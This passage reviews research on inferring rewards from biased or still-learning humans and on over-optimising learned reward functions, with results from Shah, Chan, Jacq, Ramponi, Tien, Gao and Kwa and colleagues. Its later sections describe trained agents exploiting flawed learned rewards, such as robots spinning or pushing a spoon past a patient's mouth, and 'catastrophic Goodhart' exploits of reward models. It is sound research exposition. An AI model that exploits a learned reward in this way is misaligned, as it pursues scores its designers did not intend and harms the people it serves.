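Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so a method that builds in particular ones will miss others. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that predicts what the demonstrator will do from a map and a reward function.

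The demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. One demonstrator was optimal. The other five were Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident that their moves would succeed, and underconfident that they would. Each of the six also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made twelve demonstrators in total.

Because of the planner-and-reward theorem, the network needed further information, and Shah and colleagues tried two kinds. One version of the method learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind 1,000 more. The other version used 8,000 demonstrations without rewards. Its network started as an imitation of an optimal agent, and the method then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

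They compared these with networks that assumed an optimal or a Boltzmann demonstrator throughout, and with an exact planner that assumed optimality and used no network. The scores give the true reward that an ideal agent earns by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn from known rewards | Learn from an optimal start | Exact planner, assume optimal |
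|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

Shah and colleagues' exact planner scored 98% on the optimal demonstrator but less than 9% on the Boltzmann demonstrator. If they had tested it only on the optimal demonstrator, the shared assumption would have made its score misleading.

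On average, learning the bias beat assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator by about 7 to 10 points. Known rewards helped surprisingly little. The version with them had a higher average only because it did much better with the noisy Naive and noisy Sophisticated demonstrators. Across the other ten demonstrators, it averaged 87.7, compared with 88.4 for the version without them.

Using a network instead of an exact planner lowered scores by about as much as learning the bias raised them. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98%, while the networks that learned the bias scored between 86 and 89%. The comparison with the Boltzmann assumption also favors learning more than it appears to. Shah told Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, that anyone content to assume a Boltzmann demonstrator could do without the network and get better results.

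The exact planner scored at least 96% with four of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, although it wrongly assumed they were optimal. Shah explained to Filan that the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. A method can learn most of what the test requires from a biased demonstrator that still ends up on that square. The wrong assumption would probably have lowered the score more in a task that depended on the relative sizes of several rewards.

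A method's accuracy in predicting moves did not indicate how much reward it would earn. A version without the optimal start predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids with 72% accuracy, the highest of all the methods, but earned only 2.6% of the maximum reward. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the moves but earned 98% of the maximum. Many squares have several equally good moves, which makes high accuracy difficult but can't explain why the most accurate method earned so little.

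These tests still share some assumptions with the method. The method assumes that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid, as each simulated demonstrator does, but Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The demonstrators also choose their moves with modified versions of value iteration, a standard planning algorithm whose structure the network imitates. A person who planned very differently might be harder for the network to model.

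### When irrational choices are more informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a rational one, if the method knows exactly how the person is irrational. They created each kind of irrationality by changing one part of the equation that an optimal planner solves. For example, changing the discounting gives a short-sighted agent, and changing the probabilities gives an optimistic one.

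The tests placed these agents in 20 small random worlds with ten states and 64 possible reward functions. The method applied Bayes' rule exactly and was given the type and degree of each agent's irrationality. With enough data, inference from every kind of irrational agent except one was better, at some setting, than inference from the rational agent. The exception was an agent that perceives gains and losses on a curved scale. The results in a five-by-five grid were similar.

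A simulated driving task shows the reason. The driver cares about speed to one of four degrees, which the observer tries to infer, and plans 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. A driver who plans 7 steps ahead always merges between two other cars, however much it cares about speed, so the observer learns almost nothing and gives the true answer a probability of about 25%, the same as a guess. A driver who plans only 3 steps ahead and cares enough about speed leaves the road to overtake, which raises the probability of the true answer to about 50%. This driver is worse at driving but reveals more about the reward. Boltzmann noise can help in a similar way, because it reveals how strong preferences are.

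In these tests the simulator and the method share everything except the values. This is appropriate here because Chan and colleagues wanted to know the most a method could learn from each kind of behaviour, which requires giving the method the correct model.

They then had the method wrongly treat the biased agents as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, and inference became so poor that ignoring the agents' behaviour could be better. This can happen because each misinterpreted action makes the method more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose an agent prefers a distant reward to a nearby one, but heads for the nearby one because it is too short-sighted to notice the other. The method starts by giving each preference a probability of 50%. If its Boltzmann model makes this behaviour ten times as probable for an agent that prefers the nearby reward, the probability of the truth falls to 9% after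 one observation and to 0.1% after three.

A method given the type of an agent's bias but not its strength often did better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. For short-sighted agents, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was an improvement. This is encouraging, since nobody will know a person's biases exactly. However, each simulated agent had only one bias, and all the biases came from the same family of equations. Chan and colleagues point out that people have a mixture of biases, including some that nobody has discovered.

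### Which mismatches do little harm

The damage depends on which part of the choice rule is wrong. A wrong β does little harm if the person's β is constant and all the evidence is of one kind.

If the person is more careful with some pairs than with others, the method can even rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose someone values A most and C least. A is unfamiliar and hard to assess, so they choose it over each of the others only 51% of the time, but they choose B over C 99% of the time. In every pair, they pick the option they value more in most of their choices. Yet a method that assumes a single β, given data with each pair equally often, estimates the values as about 0.8 for A, 1.5 for B and 0 for C. It ranks B first because B is chosen most often overall.

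Assuming the wrong discount rate also distorts the inferred values. Suppose an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 can have 6 now or 10 after one step. The delayed reward is worth 9 to this agent, so the log-odds of choosing it are 3. A method that is given the value of the immediate reward but assumes γ = 0.5 would infer from those log-odds that the delayed reward is 18, since half of 18 is 9. If both were available immediately, it would then choose this reward over one worth 15, although the agent values it at only 10.

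Some errors in the choice rule barely change behaviour but greatly distort the estimated values. If an agent with β = 1 values one option 14 points above another, it should choose the worse one about once in a million times. If it also slips on 1% of its answers, a method that ignores the slips estimates the gap at 4.6, less than a third of its true size, even though the slips change only 1% of the choices. With a true gap of 1, the same slips would lower the estimate by only about 2%. A method may therefore be fairly reliable for close decisions but very unreliable about which outcomes would be disastrous.

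### Confusing means with ends

A slight error in the learned rewards can do just as much damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using a world with three states. In the *common state*, the agent gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes it to the *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 per step. From there it can move to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state.

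With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. The agent does worst if it stops at the instrumental goal and loses 1 per step forever.

The instrumental goal has a true reward of −1, but its state value is about 97 points higher than that of the common state because the long wait is over. Suppose that the learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% state value, with the state value of the common state set at 0. At the instrumental goal, the learned reward is then 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.9. An agent that stays there earns 1.9 learned points per step, while one that completes the rounds earns about 1.0. An agent that maximises the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible result. With these numbers, a state-value share of just over 2% is enough to cause this. Marklund and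 colleagues prove that any fixed share, however small, has this effect if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how a common method can produce such a reward. Suppose a teacher judges a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends, as someone who thinks ahead might. The method assumes that the teacher only adds up the rewards. If the clips are single moves from the same starting point, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the method learns the state-value function, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and state value. A simulated teacher that adds up rewards would never expose this problem, because it judges clips exactly as the method assumes.

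Reward shaping guides the agent towards the goal without doing harm because it rewards the change in potential. The agent gains when it arrives at the instrumental goal and gets nothing extra for staying there. The learned reward here can do harm because it gives the agent more reward for every step that it stays.

The three-state world refutes the general claim that treating means as ends is harmless. It doesn't have to be realistic, because one counterexample is enough. But a successful toy test can't establish that a method works for every agent, because the next agent may choose differently.

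The counterexample also doesn't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Marklund and colleagues say that their first theorem covers only this example, and that their definition of confusing reward with value is probably too strict for real tasks. They expect trouble where an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily stay in states that are valuable only as steps towards them. They found a likely case in the Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent moved up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed at the top instead of going on to the key.

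## Agents that are still learning while they are observed

Nearly all the simulated agents so far choose by a rule that stays the same while they are observed. But someone who has just moved to a new town tries several cafés before she knows which one she likes, so her first visits reveal little about her taste.

Suppose there are two cafés, worth 1 and 0 to her, and she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1. For the first 100 visits she can't tell them apart, so she goes to each half the time. After that she knows which is better and picks it 73% of the time. A method that assumes she knew all along would estimate the gap between them as follows:

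| Total visits | Estimated gap (true gap 1) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 |

The early visits bias the estimate, but the bias fades as later visits outnumber them. Dropping the first 100 visits would remove the bias at once, but the observer doesn't know when she stopped experimenting.

The bias may never fade if she stops experimenting too soon. If her first coffee at the better café happened to be burnt, she might not go back, and each later visit to the other café would make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

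Learners can also reveal things that experts don't. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, give the example of a driver practising on a new circuit. The driver gets into dangerous situations that an expert would rarely get into, and learns to avoid them, which shows an observer that these situations are bad.

### Inferring rewards from successive policies

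A learner's behaviour may be poor, but the way it changes depends on the rewards. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, use this to infer the rewards from two successive policies. They assume that the learner knows the *action value* Q(s, a) of each action, which is the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its old policy π₁. (The total includes a bonus for keeping its choices varied.) The learner then adopts a new policy π₂ that follows the Boltzmann rule:

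π₂(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where α plays the role of 1/β. Jacq and colleagues call this a *soft policy improvement*.

The observer can work backwards. The logarithms of the new probabilities give the action values, up to a constant in each state. Subtracting the part that comes from later steps leaves the reward:

r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ × average of KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) over the possible next states

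Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two policies differ and is 0 if they are the same. Once the learner stops improving, the KL term disappears. For the driver at the junction, the formula with α = 1 then gives rewards of ln 0.7 and ln 0.3, the habit-based rewards from earlier. Both these rewards and those inferred from a learner differ from the true rewards by a shaping term. The observer can therefore learn about as much from a single improvement as from the finished behaviour of a Boltzmann agent, without waiting for the learner to become good.

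Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small grid world. The learner started by moving at random, which scored −19.7, and reached 0.72 after one improvement. The observer knew both policies exactly, as well as α and the effects of each move. An agent trained on the rewards the observer inferred scored 5.68, the highest score possible.

An observer usually sees only what the learner does, so Jacq and colleagues estimate each of the learner's policies from a batch of recorded moves. They then look for one reward function that explains all the improvements from one policy to the next, with a separate shaping term for each improvement. In their tests on simulated robots, both the reward function and the agent trained on it start from an imitation of the last behaviour observed, so part of the agent's success may come from imitation.

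Ramponi and colleagues object that the method requires a learner that keeps improving, whereas people make mistakes as they learn and sometimes get worse. They assume instead that the learner follows the *gradient*, meaning that it adjusts the parameters of its policy in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each step has the form

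change in parameters = learning rate × G × reward weights

where G records how much a small change in each parameter would alter the expected total of each feature.

Suppose there is one parameter and one feature, G is 5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the parameter rises by 2. The reward weight must then be 2 / (0.1 × 5) = 4. With more parameters and several steps, the method fits the weights to all the changes by least squares.

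In this basic version the observer sees the learner's parameters and learning rates. The full algorithm, LOGEL, needs only recordings of behaviour. It first estimates the parameters of each policy by imitation, then alternates between finding the best weights for given learning rates and the best learning rates for given weights. In the example, a learning rate of 0.2 and a weight of 2 would fit just as well, so the observer cannot recover the overall size of the weights, as is also the case when β is unknown. Ramponi and colleagues rescale the weights before comparing them with the planted ones.

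Their analysis also identifies an error that comes from poor estimates of G. Watching more learning steps can't remove it, and only more recordings of each policy will reduce it. The error made no visible difference in their grid world.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network. Their observer sees only trajectories, but knows the learning rate and that the learner uses REINFORCE, a standard gradient method. One trajectory contains too few moves to identify the policy, and the policy keeps changing. They therefore fit a single policy to each bundle of 15 consecutive trajectories (225 moves). Then they train the reward network so that the updates REINFORCE would make under its rewards match the differences between successive fitted policies.

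A bigger bundle provides more moves but mixes policies that are less alike. Sivakumar and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error, which shows how to balance the two effects. However, with the discount factor (0.999) and bundle size from their experiment, this limit exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless consecutive policies differ by less than about 0.002 percentage points. The proof therefore guarantees little about the experiment.

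That experiment used one 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 20 in the corner opposite the start and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. A new agent trained on the inferred rewards earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true rewards. The shape of the reward function began to appear after the first 50 of the 333 bundles. The estimates varied most for squares that the learner seldom visited. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried fitting networks of a different size from the learner's, but they did not vary the learning rule. Some of these networks did equally well, though one with 32 hidden units instead of 16 lowered the average to 46.9.

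### Helping someone who doesn't yet know what she likes

An observer may also have to act before the person has finished learning. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot in this position. (Lawrence Chan also led the study of irrational choices in the previous section.)

A *multi-armed bandit* is a set of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the person asks for a machine, and the robot decides which one to play. Only the person sees the payout. The machines could stand for different ways of arranging a desk, which she has to try before she knows how much she likes them.

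If the person already knew which machine was best and only occasionally asked for the wrong one, the robot could play the machine she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss would then stay finite however long the game went on.

This strategy can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose a familiar machine pays 1 in 50% of rounds and a new one pays 1 in 80%. She tries the new machine once, gets nothing and returns to the familiar one. The robot soon sees that she asks for the familiar machine most often, so it keeps playing that one. She never finds out that the new machine is better, and earns an average of 0.3 less per round than she could.

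A better robot would sometimes play the other machines regardless of what she asked for, so that she could learn more about them. Chan and colleagues prove that with this strategy the average loss per round falls to zero if she asks most often for the machine with the best average so far.

Someone who learns badly alone may be easy to help. For example, she might ask a robot to play the same slot machine again after a win and switch after a loss. She would never settle on the best machine, but the robot could infer from each request whether the last play had paid out. It could then do as well as the best possible player who sees the payouts directly. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, the total loss with the robot's help was 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unaided player. This works only if the robot knows which rule she follows.

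Chan and colleagues also prove that the robot can't do well unless her requests contain enough information about which machine is best. With four machines, the requests must contain at least 0.8 bits of this information for the robot to be right 90% of the time. In the simulations, learners whose first five requests contained more information tended to lose less when helped (a correlation of −0.82).

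### What a learner's choices can reveal

All these methods assume a fairly specific learning rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) asks what an observer can infer if it knows only some general properties of the learner. The observer sees states and actions but no rewards, and it makes a new estimate at every step. The results are mathematical, with no experiments.

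The first of two models of a learning agent is the *no-regret* learner, which may use any algorithm whose total regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. Its average regret per step therefore shrinks to zero. Total regret here is the reward the learner would have earned by always acting in the best way, minus the reward it did earn.

The other model, a Boltzmann learner, has a fixed β and chooses according to its current estimates of the rewards, which get closer to the true rewards over time. The total error of these estimates must also grow more slowly than T. For instance, if the error at step t is 1/√t, the total after 10,000 steps is about 200, or an average of 0.02 per step.

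Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the observer's error in three ways. The *best-response distance* is the true reward lost by choosing the actions that look best under the observer's estimate, much like the inverse learning error. The second measure is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann policies for the estimated and true rewards. The third is the largest error in the estimated value of any action. They add up each error over all the steps and ask whether the total can always grow more slowly than T:

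| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response distance | Guaranteed | Conjectured |
| KL divergence between policies | Impossible to guarantee | Conjectured |
| Largest error for any action | Impossible to guarantee | Guaranteed |

The table is the same for worlds with one state and worlds with many. In worlds with many states, the observer estimates action values instead of rewards, and errors count for less in states the learner rarely visits.

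A learner with two actions shows why the columns differ. Suppose action A is worth 1, and B is worth either 0 or 0.99. The learner tries each action once and then always takes A. Its total regret is 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, so it is a no-regret learner in both. The observer can tell that A is better, but it sees the same choices in both cases, so any estimate of the gap will be wrong by at least 0.495 in one of them. This error recurs at every step, so the total error grows in proportion to T.

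Finding the best action is much easier. In a world with one state, the observer can predict that the learner's last action is the best one. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 would eventually take A about 73% of the time if B were worth 0, and 50.25% of the time if B were worth 0.99. The observer can therefore estimate the gap in value from the log-odds of the learner's choices, as the method at the start did with the cafés. But the observer has to know β, and the guarantee begins only once the learner has tried every action, which could take a long time if there are very many.

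As in the first worked example, the agent's choices reveal the size of the gap only because it makes mistakes. If B is worth 0, the Boltzmann learner keeps losing an average of 0.27 per step through these mistakes, so it is not a no-regret learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfect Boltzmann learner eventually has to estimate every reward correctly, which may be too much to expect of people.

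The conjectures in the table are less uncertain than they look. If the observer's estimate for each action is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most 0.2 worse than the best action. In a world with one state, the guarantee in the last row therefore already limits the best-response distance once the learner has tried every action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture a sharper limit that doesn't get worse when the learner rarely takes some of its actions.

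The impossibility results apply to no-regret learners in general, so an observer who knows more about the learner may be able to do better. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) considers learners that use an *upper-confidence* rule. Such a learner adds a bonus to the average reward of each option, with a larger bonus for options it has tried less, and takes the option with the highest total. The number of times it takes a worse option is roughly proportional to 1/gap², where the gap is the difference in average reward between that option and the best one. An option that is worse by 0.1 is therefore taken about 25 times as often as one that is worse by 0.5. Guo and colleagues show that an observer who knows the rule can use these counts to estimate the rewards correctly in the long run. They also prove that, for any learner, exploring less limits how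 accurately an observer can estimate the rewards.

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) has the more modest aim of recovering the gaps that the learner *believes* exist while it is still exploring. The observer doesn't see the rewards, so it can't tell whether those beliefs are correct. The paper reports that the observer can approximately recover the believed gaps even if its model of how the learner chooses is somewhat wrong.

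If the observer can pay the learner, it could also offer 0.5 every time the learner takes B in the two-action example. If the learner settles on B, the gap must be at most 0.5. Seven offers, each halving the remaining range, would locate the gap to within 0.01. This would work with any no-regret learner that had enough time to respond to each offer. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) and *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) use payments in this way to study players in games. Even payments reveal only the differences in value between a player's actions.

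### Learners that break the assumed rule

Some of these methods have also been tested without being given the learner's rule. Jacq and colleagues ran theirs on four kinds of learner in the grid world, always assuming soft policy improvement with α = 0.7, although the true value was 0.3. The first learner differed from the assumed rule only in the value of α. The second used soft value iteration and the third used Q-learning, both standard algorithms that update estimates of action values. The fourth made random improvements.

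| Learner | Learner's best score | Agent trained on the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The agent beat the learner in three cases. It did worse than the learner with Q-learning, but the gap is small compared with the variation between runs. The last test was easier than it sounds, because Jacq and colleagues produced the random improvements by mixing a random policy with the optimal one, so each improved policy already contained part of the optimal one.

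Jacq and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots that learned with PPO, a widely used gradient-based algorithm. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, agents trained on the inferred rewards scored 1.54 with a robot arm, 1.40 with Half-Cheetah and 1.53 with Ant. With Hopper, a one-legged robot, they scored −0.99, much worse than the first observed policy. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the method wrongly inferred a reward for lying on the ground, because Hopper often falls over early in training.

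Jacq and colleagues concluded that their method hardly depends on the learner's algorithm, but Ramponi and colleagues found a learner for which it fails. Ramponi and colleagues compared the method with LOGEL in their own grid world, using four learners: Q-learning, soft policy improvement, soft value iteration and a basic gradient method. LOGEL recovered the planted weights from all four, although only the gradient learner followed the rule that LOGEL assumes. The method of Jacq and colleagues failed with the gradient learner. With Q-learning and soft value iteration, it needed more learning steps than LOGEL did.

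LOGEL also found a good reward function for Hopper. However, Ramponi and colleagues had specified in advance that the reward depended on just two features, the distance moved and the size of the robot's actions. LOGEL therefore had to find only two weights, while the other method had to fit a neural network. LOGEL's advantage may come partly from this prior information about the reward.

Chan and colleagues tested wrong learning rules most systematically. They trained a robot to help each kind of learner and then paired it with all the others. An *ε-greedy* learner usually picks the machine with the best average but sometimes picks at random. *Thompson sampling* picks each machine with the probability that it is the best one. *Upper credible limit* is a noisy upper-confidence rule that researchers have used to model people. The *Gittins index* is the optimal strategy for a bandit game with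 discounting. The table shows how much reward the robot's help added over 50 rounds:

| Actual learner | Robot knows the rule | Robot assumes ε-greedy | Robot assumes Thompson sampling | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | 2.13 | −2.18 | −3.95 |
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | 3.75 | 0.94 | 0.80 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
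| Upper credible limit | 2.43 | 1.76 | 2.51 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.77 | −1.50 |

A robot that assumed the person already knew what she liked was worse than no help for every learner except one. A robot that assumed an ε-greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners, but the ε-greedy learner did worse with any robot that assumed something else. Even a robot that assumed the correct learning rule slightly harmed the Gittins learner, which hardly needed help. Chan and colleagues attribute this harm to imperfect training of the robot.

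These results suggest that a method can tolerate some mistakes about the learning rule, but that nobody can predict which ones from the method alone. Sivakumar and colleagues offer no evidence on this, because their learner always used the rule and learning rate that the method assumed. The guarantee for Boltzmann learners requires the right choice rule and β, but not knowledge of how the learner updates its estimates.

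All the learners in these experiments were programs, and Chan and colleagues list the lack of actual human policies as a significant limitation. The learner in their table closest to a person is the upper credible limit rule, which is also the only one that benefited from a robot that ignored learning.

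## What happens when a learned value function is optimised

Most of the tests so far ended when the method returned its estimate. In practice, a developer may train a robot or a language model to score as highly as possible on that estimate. This training favours whatever behaviour the learned function rates highly, including behaviour it overrates. *Over-optimisation* means training so far that the true value levels off or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

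### Three measures of error

The usual check is to keep some comparisons out of training and count how many of them the learned function gets wrong. This requires only people's answers, so it works even when nobody knows the true values. The other two measures need planted values.

*Reward distance* compares the learned reward function with the planted one directly. It has to ignore doubling and shaping, which leave the best behaviour unchanged. EPIC, a measure from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), first removes any shaping by rewriting each reward function r as

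C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + average of [γ·r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ·r(S, A, S′)]

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two rewritten functions and turns it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the functions differ only in scale, shaping or an added constant, and 1 if they are opposites. *STARC* (2023) gives a general framework for such measures and compares many variants, including several of EPIC.

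*Regret* after optimisation is the inverse learning error from the first section, the true reward lost by acting on the learned function.

The three measures can disagree even in the first worked example, where the planted values were 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Two faulty estimates of those values appeared there:

| Estimate of A, B, C | Pairs ranked correctly | EPIC distance | Option chosen | Regret |
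|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6, 1.8, 0.1 | 2 of 3 | 0.31 | B | 1 |
| 2, −3, 0 | 2 of 3 | 0.55 | A | 0 |

Each estimate gets one pair wrong, but the estimate closer to the planted values leads to the worse choice. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* proves that the EPIC distance limits the regret of the best policy, and reports that the distance predicted the performance of trained agents, even in new environments. An upper limit on regret still allows a closer estimate to lead to a worse choice.

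The distance also depends on which states and actions the researcher averages over. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC's first step evaluates the learned function on inputs that are unlike its training data and for which its values are inaccurate.

### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 possible behaviours, with true values from 0 to 1. The learned function is exactly right about all of them except the worst, which it scores at 2 instead of 0. It ranks 99.98% of random pairs correctly, but an agent that maximises it always picks the worst behaviour. If there were 100 times as many behaviours and the function still misjudged only the worst, its error rate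 would be 100 times lower, but the regret would be the same.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found a similar gap with simulated robots. Their three tasks were moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. For each task, a neural network learned a reward function from 52,326 comparisons that the researchers had generated from a planted reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the planted one:

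| Task | Test comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with planted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The training itself had worked. In Reacher, the robot trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 by that reward, while the robot that reached the target scored only 3.4. The learned reward function scored the wrong behaviour higher, and training produced that behaviour.

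In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction almost always brought it closer to the mouth. The network learned to reward the direction instead of the closeness, and the trained robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In Reacher, the recorded data contained a slight correlation between fast movement and high reward, so the robot folded its arm and spun. Removing the inputs that had no effect on the planted reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved Reacher. It didn't help with feeding, because the planted reward there does depend on the spoon's position.

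Adding noise to the simulated teacher made the problem harder to detect. When Tien and colleagues gave the teacher Boltzmann errors, or let it skip pairs of bad attempts, accuracy on test comparisons was at least as high as with a perfect teacher, but the robots did far worse. By EPIC distance, the rewards learned with noise were closer to the planted reward than those learned without it when measured on the training data, but further away when measured on the states the robots visited while optimising, so a researcher who measured only on the training data would have picked the worse reward function.

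### True value plus an independent error

In the simplest toy model of this problem, as in the model by Kwa and colleagues from the first section, the learned function gives each option an apparent value U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. Both V and X are standard normal. Optimising then means choosing the option with the highest apparent value out of 1,000, which researchers call *best-of-n sampling*.

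The largest of 1,000 standard normal numbers is 3.24 on average. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the chosen option has an apparent value of about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule for how much of this is real. If V and X are normal and average zero,

expected true value = apparent value × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

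The two variances are equal here, so half of the apparent value, about 2.3, is real. This is better than a random option, which is worth 0 on average, but worse than the 3.2 that choosing by true value would have gained.

The shape of the error matters more than its typical size. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare only slowly, more slowly than in any exponential distribution. One example is Student's t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which looks much like a normal distribution near the middle and has a variance of 3. The table compares it with normal errors:

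| Error | Options searched | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 1,000 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 1,000,000 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Student's t, variance 3 | 1,000 | 14 | 0.35 |
| Student's t, variance 3 | 1,000,000 | 140 | 0.03 |

With a normally distributed error, a wider search still finds better options. With the heavy-tailed error, the true value of the chosen option starts at 0 for a random choice, rises a little as the search widens, and then falls back towards 0, because the chosen option is almost always the one with the most extreme error. Kwa and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail.

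### Staying close to the original model

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty for its KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep its output close to the kind of text on which the reward function was accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward function's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence and still be no better than the original. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*.

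With the t-distributed error, for example, about one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. Suppose a model gives such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average learned reward rises by about 15, while its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in 100,000 times, the average reward rises by the same amount and the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the learned reward had a normal distribution with the same variance, its average could rise by at most 1.1 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats.

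These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the learned reward and the KL would both keep growing. They also prove that if the true value and the error are independent and *light-tailed* (not heavy-tailed), and the true value has no upper limit, then the true value grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

To find out which case applies in practice, they examined the scores that two open reward models gave to large samples of text. A small model based on Pythia 1.4B scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens, and its scores looked roughly normal. So did Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 texts written by a chat model, although its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by over 13 nats but the average reward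 by less than 0.03, so it wouldn't be an efficient exploit. This is decent evidence that these models' errors are light-tailed, though the scores combine true value with error, and a stronger search might have found worse cases.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds the learned reward of the answer chosen by best-of-n sampling. If the tail of the reward is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the learned reward of that answer grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), so the most severe form of catastrophic Goodhart does not occur. The result does not cover the t-distribution, whose tail is heavier.

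The assumption of independence is probably the weaker one. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But an apparent value of 10 almost certainly belongs to a middling option with a large error, because a true value of 10 is far rarer. However hard the search, the average true value of the selected options never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.)

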